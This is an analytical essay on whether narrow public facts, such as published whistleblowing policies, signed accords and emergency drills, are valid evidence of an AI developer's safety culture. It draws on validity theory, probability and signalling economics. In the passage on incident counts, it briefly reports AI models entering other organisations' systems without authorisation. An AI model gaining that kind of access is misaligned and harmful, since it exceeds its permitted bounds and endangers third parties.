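# Cheap observable indicators as evidence of safety at AI developers

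## The indicators, and what they are supposed to show

Cheap observable indicators of safety are narrow facts about an AI developer that an outsider can check with little time or money, such as whether the company has published a policy, held an emergency drill or been listed in a public register. Regulators, investors and others use these facts to judge something much broader, usually the company's safety culture, which is roughly how much priority its people give to safety when it conflicts with their other goals. A strong safety culture is a latent property, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and people have to infer it from signs. People have long made this inference in aviation, nuclear power and the railways, but it is newer for AI developers.

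### From policy to practice

Take a whistleblowing policy, a company's rules for staff who want to report wrongdoing or danger. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its policy in October 2024, before any other leading developer, and in January 2026 OpenAI (2026) brought out a much longer version. In it the company forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It offers an anonymous reporting line, and it tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without notifying OpenAI first. An outsider who reads all this may conclude that OpenAI's staff can safely raise concerns. For that conclusion to hold, five things have to be true:

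1. The policy exists, and its text offers the protection in question.
2. Staff know about it.
3. Staff trust it.
4. Staff who have a concern use it.
5. Managers act on what they hear, and the person who spoke up comes to no harm.

Anyone with a web browser can check that the policy exists, but that doesn't verify any of the four remaining steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding if the steps above it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

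The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies, has looked for evidence on the later steps. In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it judged that OpenAI's new policy at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations and was the most comprehensive at any leading developer. But it found nothing in the policy about monitoring the reporting system, measuring its performance or regularly reporting how much staff use it. OpenAI may do all of this internally. AIWI's undated comparison of six developers, *AI Companies*, shows none that publishes the outcomes of its reporting system.

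The evidence on whether staff know about and trust their internal channels is discouraging but thin. *Call on AI Companies*, a post for AIWI's campaign to make whistleblowing policies public, draws on interviews in which many staff at AI developers did not know, understand or trust these channels. Because AIWI supports whistleblowers, it probably hears more from staff who distrust the channels than from those who are satisfied with them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI in autumn 2026 warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

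OpenAI's policy promises less to employees worried about AI safety than a casual reader would assume, because it handles those worries differently from misconduct. For misconduct, OpenAI opens an investigation, aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, and undertakes to give an update within thirty days in ordinary circumstances. A worry about a model goes to the compliance team, which consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadlines for it. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous still has a promise of a hearing and a promise against retaliation, both of which are worth having.

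The indicator can mislead in the other direction too. For *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, asked several of them about their policies. xAI and Anthropic answered that they had a policy but had not made it public. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. An outsider who counts only published policies would give all three the same mark. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how, a few weeks later, Anthropic published the part of its rules covering suspected breaches of its own safety policy. Publication changed the indicator immediately, but it seems unlikely to have changed working life at Anthropic.

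AIWI itself made the same kind of inference when writing about OpenAI's 2024 policy. It argued that other developers' systems were unlikely to be stronger, because no other developer had published a policy. That may well be right, but AIWI was inferring the quality of systems nobody had examined from the absence of a document.

### Three indicators, read literally

A signed policy, a drill record and a registry entry make useful test cases, because each gives an outsider one solid fact.

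The signed policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it alongside President Trump. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys the most advanced models should have internal controls on what those models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatures show an outsider that six executives signed this text on a certain day, but someone would have to find out separately whether any of the six companies had such a board committee before then or set one up afterward.

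Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) lists one company as having held at least one full live emergency drill in the previous twelve months. The company also has a written response plan, with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), drills are meant to keep response procedures and the lessons of close calls fresh in people's minds. The drill record shows that a drill took place, but not what it simulated, who took part or whether anyone fixed what went wrong. It would list a drill that exposed a broken shutdown procedure the same way as one that ran smoothly, even though the first may have done more good.

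Organisers often withhold such details. When a US cybersecurity agency ran a simulated AI incident with companies in June 2024, it did not disclose the scenario. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes this as standard practice for such exercises.

A registry entry shows that a named organisation met the conditions for a listing. Those conditions can be anything from a completed form to a lengthy inspection, so the entry means little to someone who has not read them. The conditions in rail are demanding. The French operator SNCF Mobilités holds a safety certificate from the national rail safety authority, which has to approve the company's system for managing safety. Yet serious accidents and a high rate of injuries at work led the SNCF group to review its safety methods completely, according to a chapter by its representative and others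 in *Safety Cultures, Safety Models* (Gilbert, Journé and colleagues, 2018). Outside experts told the group that its safety system lacked a "human" dimension, although SNCF had worked on human and organisational factors for more than twenty years.

### What safety culture is

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in 1986 in its review of the Chernobyl accident. In 1991, the panel's report INSAG-4 defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure nuclear safety gets the attention it warrants as an overriding priority. Électricité de France (EDF), which runs the French nuclear plants, based its approach on that report during the 1990s. It later concluded from the same report that safety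 culture involves every level of management as well as the behaviour of individuals.

Later definitions have kept the idea of priority. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) defines safety culture as, at its core, the priority an organisation gives to safety in its assumptions, values and practices, and in the visible things that express them. Priority is comparative, and an airline can be perfectly safe only by not flying, so the interesting cases are those in which safety requires extra money or time. Outsiders seldom see a company decide such a case.

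The organisational theorist Edgar Schein divided culture into three levels. Artefacts are its visible signs, such as logos, office layout and styles of communication. Espoused beliefs and values are what the organisation professes in mission statements, written policies and public statements. Shared assumptions are what members take for granted about how the organisation meets serious difficulties, and are so deeply held that neither staff nor leaders can readily put them into words. At an AI developer, one such assumption might be that the company will delay a launch when the safety team asks for more time, or that it will never do so.

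In Schein's terms, a whistleblowing policy and a signed accord are espoused values, and a drill record or a certificate is best classed as an artefact. Cheap indicators sit on these two levels because an outsider can read a document or look up an entry but has no comparable way to check an assumption. Some of Schein's artefacts are revealing, such as who gets rewarded or punished and how managers handle conflict, but only people inside the company can see them. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose summary of Schein the National Academies quote, observe that artefacts are the easiest part of a culture to change and assumptions the hardest. Companies therefore tend to find it easy to produce the indicators that outsiders can easily check.

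Safety climate is narrower than safety culture: it is what staff say at a given time about the priority of safety. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. The National Academies warn against treating survey results as the culture itself, because a survey can capture only the surface of a culture at one moment. Climate is still closer to daily work than a policy is. Measuring it can give direct evidence of whether staff know about and trust a reporting channel, but only if someone is able to ask them.

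Some people who work on safety culture doubt that it is one thing. The foreword to the volume by Gilbert and colleagues, written more than thirty years after the term appeared, describes "theoretical debates and quarrels" over the concept and discusses whether it is a system of values or a tool for prescribing behaviour. The book's industrial contributors complain of a "safety cloud" of competing models and methods. EDF's experience gives some support to this doubt. One of its teams described safety culture through six themes, about thirty sub-themes and some hundred items, but the company found this scheme too detailed to fit all of its professions, which have their own safety cultures. At an AI developer, the safety cultures of the people who train models, secure servers and set launch dates could easily differ as much as those of reactor operators and maintenance technicians.

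An organisation can also be strong in some parts of safety culture and weaker in others. The psychologist James Reason divided a good safety culture into a reporting culture, a just culture (one that does not punish honest mistakes), a flexible culture and a learning culture. When the safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its own staff in 2023, officials read the answers as showing strong reporting and just cultures and a weaker learning culture. Only 37 per cent of staff replied, so this is modest evidence. Still, staff could plausibly report problems freely in an office that changes little in response.

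The National Academies take a more settled view. They grant that definitions of safety culture vary but see a common core, and they cite a large body of research behind lists of its traits, such as the IAEA's ten. One of those traits is that personnel feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, which is what the outsider hoped to learn from OpenAI's policy. Still, the doubters' point seems more useful to someone judging a company from a distance. Evidence could settle whether the staff who train a model can delay its release. But there may be no single answer to whether the company as a whole has a strong safety culture, and an indicator drawn from one department is weak evidence about another.

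### Why outsiders use indicators anyway

Outsiders most often turn to safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that such policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, along with tests, security measures and conditions for halting development. Regulators, investors, business customers and people deciding where to work all rely on evidence of this kind. Investors have reason to care, since Anthropic warned them in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

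Few of these people can get better evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now the companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. AIWI advises insiders to find out, before reporting a concern, how the company treated earlier complainants, and to look at court filings, colleagues' experiences and whether managers take the training seriously. This is sensible advice, but a pension fund or a hospital buying software could follow very little of it.

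Outsiders also need to compare companies, and yes-or-no facts let them compare six developers in a way that a detailed description of one does not. Published ratings depend on this. However, readers can infer more from a table than its compilers intended. AIWI notes that its own comparison assesses only transparency, not the quality of the system, the culture or any past retaliation.

Counting accidents instead of examining documents does not work for the worst accidents, because they are too rare. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the Federal Aviation Administration's limit on catastrophic failures in aircraft, which is less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a design meets this limit would take about three times that exposure,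 or some 340,000 plane-years, without an accident.

AI developers have far shorter histories. Campos and colleagues suggest, as an example of a tolerable risk, a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If we assume for simplicity that the years are independent, a developer with a risk of exactly 10 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without such an event (0.9⁵). A developer with a tenth of that risk has a 95 per cent chance. Five clean years are only about 1.6 times as likely at the safer developer, so they are weak evidence of safety.

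Smaller incidents are frequent enough to count. Anthropic, for example, has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. But the count depends on how thoroughly a company searches its own logs and what it discloses, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean few incidents.

Campos and colleagues want developers to use proxies openly. A developer would set a tolerable level of risk, work out step by step how a model might cause harm, and use those steps to derive measurable signals, such as a model's score on a hacking task, with a threshold for each. Because the developer has written down the steps between signal and harm, people can at least debate the signal's construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the thing it is named after. For a signed accord or a drill record, outsiders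 usually have to supply those steps themselves.

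## How an indicator can measure a hidden property

Like safety, intelligence and anxiety cannot be observed directly, so psychologists infer them from answers and behaviour. They have argued since the 1950s about when such inferences are sound, and much of what they worked out also applies to organisations. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) applies the same principles to attributes of groups and institutions, and to any way of recording them, with the school dropout rate as one example. By that standard, "has a published safety policy" is a score with two possible values.

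### Three accounts of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out construct validity for properties that have no accepted standard measure. A tester can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, but there is no reference measurement of anxiety to check an anxiety test against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking the test against everything that theory predicts about anxious people. They called the whole system of expected relations, among hidden properties and between those properties and observable facts, a nomological network. A test gains validity as its scores turn out to fit the network.

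They illustrated this with an invented test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might equally measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, high scorers seem tense to their fraternity brothers, patients with anxiety states score higher than people without a diagnosis, and scores are almost unrelated to social class or career plans. The last result makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

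A network for safety culture would include the expectation that developers with strong cultures publish safety policies more often than others do. It would also include expectations about their other behavior, such as letting safety staff delay a launch, investigating close calls and passing bad news to regulators. A published policy would gain validity as an indicator if developers that had one did these things more often than developers that didn't, and it would lose validity if the two groups differed only in the size of their legal departments. Until someone checks, the indicator rests only on a plausible story about why a safe company would publish a policy, and Cronbach and Meehl specifically warned against accepting such stories as validation.

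A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose a developer with a published policy releases a model over the objections of its safety team. The policy may be a poor indicator of safety culture. The theory may be wrong, and companies with strong cultures may sometimes overrule their safety teams for good reasons. Or the outsider may have misunderstood what happened. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for all three explanations and asked anyone who revises the theory to test the new version on fresh data. Few psychologists validate their measures this thoroughly, and Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

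Messick put more weight on what people do with a score. He defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on the score. So the same indicator can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. A hospital might reasonably drop a software supplier from its shortlist for having no safety policy, but an investor would be wrong to treat a policy as proof of a strong safety culture.

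Messick also named two ways any measure can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the measure leaves out important parts of the property. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ for reasons unrelated to the property. Both are serious problems with using a published policy as a measure, because it covers little of what people mean by safety culture and a company with many lawyers can produce one more easily than a company with none. If the hospital turns away a careful ten-person developer because nobody there had time to write a policy, the harm comes from a defect in the measure, and for Messick that counts against its validity. Turning away a careless developer also harms that developer, but this doesn't count against the measure's validity because the measure has worked correctly.

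Some specialists think Messick's concept of validity covers too much. Shepard (2016) agrees with him that researchers should judge validity for particular uses. But she calls the four-part matrix in which he arranged evidence and consequences a mistake, because it led people to separate aspects of validity that belong together.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. For publishing a policy to be a valid measure of safety culture, companies must really differ in safety culture, and these differences must affect which of them publish a policy. This makes the last section's doubts about whether safety culture is a single thing serious, because a score can't measure an attribute that doesn't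 exist.

The causal half of the definition is also hard to meet. A developer may publish a policy because a law requires it, a large customer asked for it or its competitors have one. Anthropic had a whistleblowing policy before it published any of it, so a change in its culture probably didn't cause the publication. But culture doesn't have to be the only cause. If a strong culture makes publication even slightly more likely, the indicator is valid in this sense, though it may be too noisy to be very useful.

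The three accounts differ on an invented case in which rich developers pay law firms to write their safety policies, and also have better safety cultures because their wealth lets them be patient. Policies and good cultures are therefore correlated. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, this correlation is evidence that the policy measures safety culture, at least until someone compares developers of equal wealth. On Messick's, a buyer might defend using the policy as a rough screen. On Borsboom's, the policy doesn't measure safety culture at all, because improving a developer's culture wouldn't make it more likely to have a policy. The disagreement matters in practice because the correlation would disappear as soon as poorer developers began to download a free template.

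Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares how the three accounts apply to tests of large language models (LLMs) and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. He doubts that a model has "reasoning" inside it in the sense Borsboom's account requires, and he thinks Messick's account gives too little guidance on what reasoning is. He adds that researchers can easily run the same model through many more tests, which makes it practical to build a rich network.

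His reasons apply less well to companies. It is fairly clear what it would mean for two developers to differ in how they decide whether to delay a launch, and such differences can have effects. But we can't run a company through fifty more tests. So someone judging a developer would probably do best to ask first, as Borsboom does, what caused the indicator, and then use Messick's account to decide what to do with the answer.

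### Four checks on a safety-culture indicator

Whichever account they favour, researchers use much the same practical checks.

Content validity is how fully a set of items covers the property being measured. James Reason divided a good safety culture into reporting, just, flexible and learning cultures. To test a set of indicators for content validity, an outsider could ask people who have worked at AI developers which of these four parts each indicator bears on. A whistleblowing policy would fall under the reporting and just cultures. An emergency drill would fall under the flexible culture, and also under the learning culture if the company wrote up what went wrong and fixed it. A checklist of only published policies would probably cover very little of the learning culture.

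Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions or tasks for AI models, have gaps of this kind. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. About 93 per cent of the relevant coverage concerned models' tendency to make things up or how reliably they perform. None of the questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These capabilities may be harder to test, but a regulator worried about losing control of AI would most want to know about them.

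Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same property. For a published policy, the obvious test is whether staff at companies that have one give better answers in an anonymous survey about safety than staff at companies that don't. Using a different method matters because two ratings that both draw on company websites will tend to agree whether or not the websites are accurate. Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to many successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to fewer predictions or predictions about very similar behaviour, because a rival explanation is unlikely to account for such varied results equally well.

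An indicator has discriminant validity when it is unrelated to things that should be separate from the property it measures. A published policy, for example, may reflect a company's size, legal budget, age or home country's laws rather than its culture. One way to test this is to compare developers that are alike in these respects and see whether those with stronger cultures still publish more often. Of the four checks, cheap indicators are probably most likely to fail this one, since nearly all of them are documents and large companies produce more documents of every kind.

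An indicator has predictive validity if it forecasts a later outcome, called the criterion. One could record which developers had a safety policy at the start of 2026, then see over the next two years which of them delayed a launch when tests went badly or kept their promises to staff who raised concerns. The criterion needs checking too. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a psychiatrist who judged a patient "rigid" partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. If a test gave a different result, the psychiatrist's judgement might be the one in error. Published incident counts are also a flawed criterion because they partly reflect how hard a company looks for incidents.

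A poor criterion can still be a useful place to start. People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable, and they accepted the thermometer partly because it roughly agreed with touch. But the thermometer gave much more consistent results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. A theory of heat eventually explained why it worked, and nobody now uses touch to correct a thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl called this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. An indicator of safety culture could in principle develop in the same way, starting from rough agreement with experts' impressions and eventually predicting a wide range of behaviour better than the experts do. None of the indicators in the last section is close to doing this.

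### Effects and ingredients

All of this assumes that the property causes the indicator, as temperature causes a thermometer reading. Statisticians call such an indicator reflective. A formative indicator is instead one of the things that make up the property. The textbook example is socio-economic status, which researchers often calculate from income, education and occupation, so a large pay rise in itself raises a person's status in this sense.

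An emergency drill can be a reflective or a formative indicator, depending on what the outsider wants to infer. Managers who take emergencies seriously are more likely to set aside an afternoon for a drill, so the drill is an effect of their attitude and a reflective indicator of how much priority they give to safety. The same drill is a formative indicator of how well prepared the company is for an emergency, because having practised the response is part of being prepared, whoever ordered the practice and for whatever reason.

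The difference is easiest to see when an outsider forces the company to act. If a regulator orders every developer to hold a drill, all of them become somewhat better prepared. But the drill no longer shows which managers care about safety, since the careless ones held it too, and being made to hold it doesn't by itself make them care. A compulsory drill may change attitudes over time if it frightens people, but even if it helps cause a safety culture, it isn't evidence that one existed beforehand.

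Reflective and formative indicators also need different statistics. Reflective indicators are effects of one cause, so they should correlate with each other, and one that correlates with none of the others is suspect. Formative indicators need not correlate at all. A company could have an excellent backup system and never hold drills, and both facts would matter for its preparedness. Dropping one of several reflective indicators makes the score somewhat less precise, while dropping a formative one changes what the score means. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high agreement among a test's items can lower its validity if we have no theoretical reason to expect the items to agree.

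By Borsboom's definition, a formative score doesn't measure anything, because the property doesn't produce it. It is better treated as an index, like a consumer price index, and judged by whether it includes the right things in the right proportions. The proportions are easy to overlook. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a plain average over all questions therefore rewards legal knowledge much more than chemistry, although there is no reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence. A safety checklist with ten entries about documents and one about launch decisions has the same problem.

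### What benchmark research adds

AI researchers have recently begun to apply validity theory to benchmarks, which developers and journalists often treat as measures of reasoning or intelligence. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports on a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence for their validity.

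Branford and Kraft describe a procedure that would prevent some of this. The researcher starts with the background concept, which is everything that different people mean by a term, and then settles on one explicit definition for one purpose, the systematised concept. The researcher designs an instrument and takes measurements only after choosing that definition. For a developer, the background concept might be safety culture in all its senses. A systematised version could be "staff who train a model can delay its release when they find a serious problem". The instrument might then be a review of the last ten release decisions. An outsider who starts with what the company has published works in the opposite direction and has to find a concept that fits the documents.

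To test reasoning, Freiesleben would first use an established theory of human cognition to write down how reasoning should relate to other abilities. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory, for example, and have little to do with emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a test for each narrow task that reasoning involves, checks each test separately, combines the results and sees whether the expected relations appear in the data. Some studies suggest that models reason very well but have poor working memory, which doesn't fit the human pattern. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first then, because benchmark design is still immature. It seems right to suspect the checklist first when assessing AI developers too, because such checklists have had far less testing than the main theories of safety culture.

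It helps to ask what score a subject without the property would get. Caban describes an evaluation of ten benchmarks for AI agents, in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks in an airline-booking test. Sühr and colleagues give a similar example from personality tests, where average human scores on a scale from 1 to 5 lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. Because these tests word some items positively and others negatively, a model that gives the same answer to every question also scores near the middle, and so looks human. Sühr and colleagues adopt Meehl's demand that researchers expose a theory to "grave danger" by testing it in ways it could easily fail. Checking whether a large AI company has published a safety policy is a very weak test of whether its safety culture is strong, because the company would probably pass either way.

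Sühr and colleagues' main complaint is that researchers give models tests designed for people. A questionnaire's scoring depends on how a particular population answered it. In the usual model, a respondent's answer to item *i* is

X*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*ξ + ε*ᵢ*

where ξ is the hidden trait, α*ᵢ* is a baseline for the item, λ*ᵢ* (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε*ᵢ* is noise. Comparing two populations requires measurement invariance, which means that members of both who have the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers. If the loadings differ between people and language models, then equal scores need not mean equal traits.

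The same caution applies to using a safety-culture checklist from nuclear power or aviation to assess AI developers. An airline and an AI company with equally good cultures may produce very different paperwork, if only because regulators have asked airlines for it for decades. Invariance can also fail between AI developers, since a start-up with thirty staff may talk through matters that a large company covers in written procedures. Freiesleben is more willing than Sühr and colleagues to start from theories made for humans and correct them later. His approach seems reasonable for companies, because an AI developer, like an airline, is at least an organisation of people. But it is much safer to borrow another industry's list of traits than its standard for a good score.

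Companies differ from models in ways that affect measurement. Researchers can run a model thousands of times, change one word in a question to see the effect, and compare the model with thousands of others, but they can observe only one history of a company. The people who write a company's policies are seldom the people who train its models. Its staff and managers also change, so a score from two years ago may no longer describe it accurately.

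### How much one published policy should change an outsider's mind

The theory so far covers what kind of evidence would establish that an indicator is valid. Probability theory can show how much evidence a valid but noisy indicator provides. The figures that follow are invented, and for simplicity they divide developers into those with strong safety cultures and those with weak ones.

Suppose that 30 per cent of developers have a strong culture, and that 95 per cent of strong developers and 60 per cent of weak ones publish a safety policy. Among 1,000 developers, 285 of the 300 strong ones and 420 of the 700 weak ones would publish a policy. Of the 705 developers with a policy, 285 are strong, so learning that a developer has one should raise the probability that its culture is strong from 30 per cent to about 40 per cent. Of the 295 developers without a policy, only 15 are strong, so learning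 that a developer has none should lower the probability to about 5 per cent.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the property is present, divided by its probability if the property is absent. The ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, for a published policy and 0.05/0.40, or one eighth, for a missing one. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the updated odds. If the prior probability is 0.30, the prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A published policy raises them to about 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of 0.40.

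A published policy is weak evidence because 60 per cent of weak developers also have one, and that share is likely to rise once customers or regulators reward publication. The absence of a published policy is much stronger evidence, but only if strong developers almost always publish. If 80 per cent of them published instead of 95, not finding a policy would lower the probability that a developer is strong to about 0.18 rather than 0.05. This possibility is worth taking seriously because some companies told the Future of Life Institute that they had whistleblowing policies but kept them private.

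Some indicators are harder to fake, such as a documented decision to postpone a major launch because safety staff asked for it. If half of strong developers but only 5 per cent of weak ones have such a record, the likelihood ratio is 10, and finding the record would raise the probability that a developer is strong from 0.30 to about 0.81. Finding no record would lower it only to about 0.18, since many strong developers will never have needed to postpone a launch.

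Outsiders rarely rely on a single fact, so suppose that a developer has four: a safety policy, a whistleblowing policy, a signed accord and a drill record. Let each be as common among strong and weak developers as the safety policy was. If the four are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 6.3, and the probability of a strong culture rises to about 0.73. This looks like a respectable case built from cheap materials. (It is also fragile. With three of the four present and one missing, the probability is about 0.18, which is lower than before the outsider looked at anything.)

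In this calculation, "independent" means that among developers with equally strong cultures, those with a safety policy are no more likely than the others to have a whistleblowing policy, an accord or a drill record. That is hard to believe, because many companies have a policy team whose job is to produce these things. In the extreme case, a company with such a team has all four indicators and a company without one has none. Anyone who has seen the first indicator can then predict the other three, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.40.

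The truth will usually lie between these two cases. Suppose the outsider thinks it equally likely, whatever the developer's culture, that one team produced all four indicators or that they arose independently. The probability is then about 0.51, so an even chance of a common source removes about two thirds of the increase from 0.40 to 0.73 that the three extra indicators would provide if they were independent.

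Caban describes the same difficulty in benchmarks for AI agents, where separate stages generate the tasks, simulate the users and judge the results. If the stages keep 70, 80 and 75 per cent of the valid signal, then by his rule of thumb the final score keeps at most 42 per cent. He considers even this too optimistic when the same provider's models handle several stages, because they share biases. Judges who all see the same distorted conversation can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Published ratings of AI developers could also agree and be wrong when they draw on the same public documents.

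An outsider can at least check whether the indicators share a source. If the same office signed all four documents, or if they appeared within a few weeks of each other before a funding round, the outsider can reasonably count them as little more than one piece of evidence. A drill that the engineering team organised on its own initiative two years earlier deserves to be counted separately.

### Why ten developers are too few

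The example assumed its percentages. To estimate them, someone would have to find out by other means which developers have strong cultures and then count the policies in each group. Only about ten developers make the most advanced models, so on the assumptions above there would be three strong ones and seven weak ones to count. If four of the seven weak developers had policies, the estimate for weak developers would be 57 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 18 to 90 per cent. A published policy would raise the probability of a strong culture from 0.30 to about 0.69 if the true figure were 18 per cent, but would hardly raise it if the figure were 90 per cent.

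When psychologists have no direct measure to check indicators against, they often use factor analysis to look for hidden variables in the correlations among the indicators. If answers to twenty questions about anxiety rise and fall together, a single hidden factor may explain the pattern. The method estimates the loadings in the equation above, and a questionnaire's designers can drop items with low loadings. One might hope to use it to test whether a policy, a drill and an accord all reflect one safety culture.

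Ten companies are too few to establish from correlations between indicators that the indicators share a hidden cause such as safety culture. A correlation of 0.5 in a sample of ten has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to 0.86, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to very strong. Twenty indicators produce 190 correlations, and even if no two indicators were related, about nine or ten of these would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. An analyst looking for a safety-culture factor could easily mistake these chance correlations for evidence of one.

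Collecting more indicators about the same companies makes this worse. Ten companies can differ from their average in at most nine independent ways, so nine artificial factors can perfectly reproduce the correlations among any number of indicators, whatever hidden properties the companies really have. The standard fitting method also breaks down once there are as many indicators as companies. Indicators that every company satisfies don't help either. If all ten have published a safety policy, for example, that indicator doesn't vary, so its correlation with anything else is undefined.

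The ten companies are not independent cases, because AI developers hire each other's staff and read each other's policies. The common elements METR found in their safety frameworks may partly reflect copying. Following the same companies for five years would give fifty rows of data, but still only ten companies, most of which would change little from year to year. Model evaluators have far more cases to work with. Sühr and colleagues mention a single public leaderboard with more than 4,500 models, although many are variants of one another.

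Messick expected that small samples would sometimes rule out the usual studies. He thought that other kinds of evidence could then count for more, provided that together they make a compelling argument. One kind that he, Cronbach and Meehl all valued is the study of process, which means watching how a subject arrives at an answer. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, an observer will notice this after watching a few students, without needing a correlation.

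Studying the process at a developer means finding out how an indicator came about. For a safety policy, this includes who asked for it, whether engineers or only lawyers helped to write it, and whether anyone at the company has ever cited it in an argument about a launch, and what happened next. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, a more recent proposal in psychology, recommends judging theories by how well they explain the facts, which can also be done for a single company. If a policy appeared a week before a legal deadline, the deadline is an obvious explanation that doesn't involve safety culture. It is much harder to explain without safety culture why a company would write a policy after a close call and then follow it even when that put it at a disadvantage. However, most of these facts are inside the company, so collecting them takes more work than observing the indicator.

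## Why indicators lose value when developers are rewarded for them

In the last section's example, 60 per cent of developers with weak safety cultures published a safety policy. Once a policy helps win over customers, investors or governments, even a company that cares little about safety has a good reason to publish one.

Suppose the share of weak developers with a policy therefore rises from 60 to 90 per cent, while the share among strong developers stays at 95 per cent. Of 1,000 developers, 285 strong and 630 weak ones now have a policy. Seeing one raises the probability of a strong culture from 0.30 to only about 0.31, compared with 0.40 before. A missing policy also becomes weaker evidence. Because 15 of the 85 developers without one are strong, it lowers the probability to about 0.18, compared with 0.05 before. An investor who still uses the old percentages will overestimate the probability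 of a strong culture at the 915 developers with a policy, even though no developer has become less safe.

### What a signal has to cost

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what employers can learn from an applicant's education when applicants know it will raise their pay. He concluded that education can distinguish productive applicants from the rest only if getting it is less of a burden for the productive ones, counting time and effort as well as money. To separate the two groups completely, the extra pay must make the education worthwhile for productive applicants but not for the others.

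In his numerical example, workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2. Studying to level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. An employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't study if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, which means *y*\* is above 1. The more productive workers will study if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, which means *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though studying adds nothing to what they produce.

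The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 10 to any developer, and signing a public pledge costs 1. Safe and unsafe developers both gain 9 by signing, so both sign and outsiders learn nothing. Now suppose outsiders ask developers to accept unannounced inspections instead. These cost a safe developer 2, mostly in staff time. They cost an unsafe developer 15, because it would have to look safe all year rather than for one day. The safe developer would gain 8 by agreeing and the unsafe one would lose 5, so only the safe one agrees.

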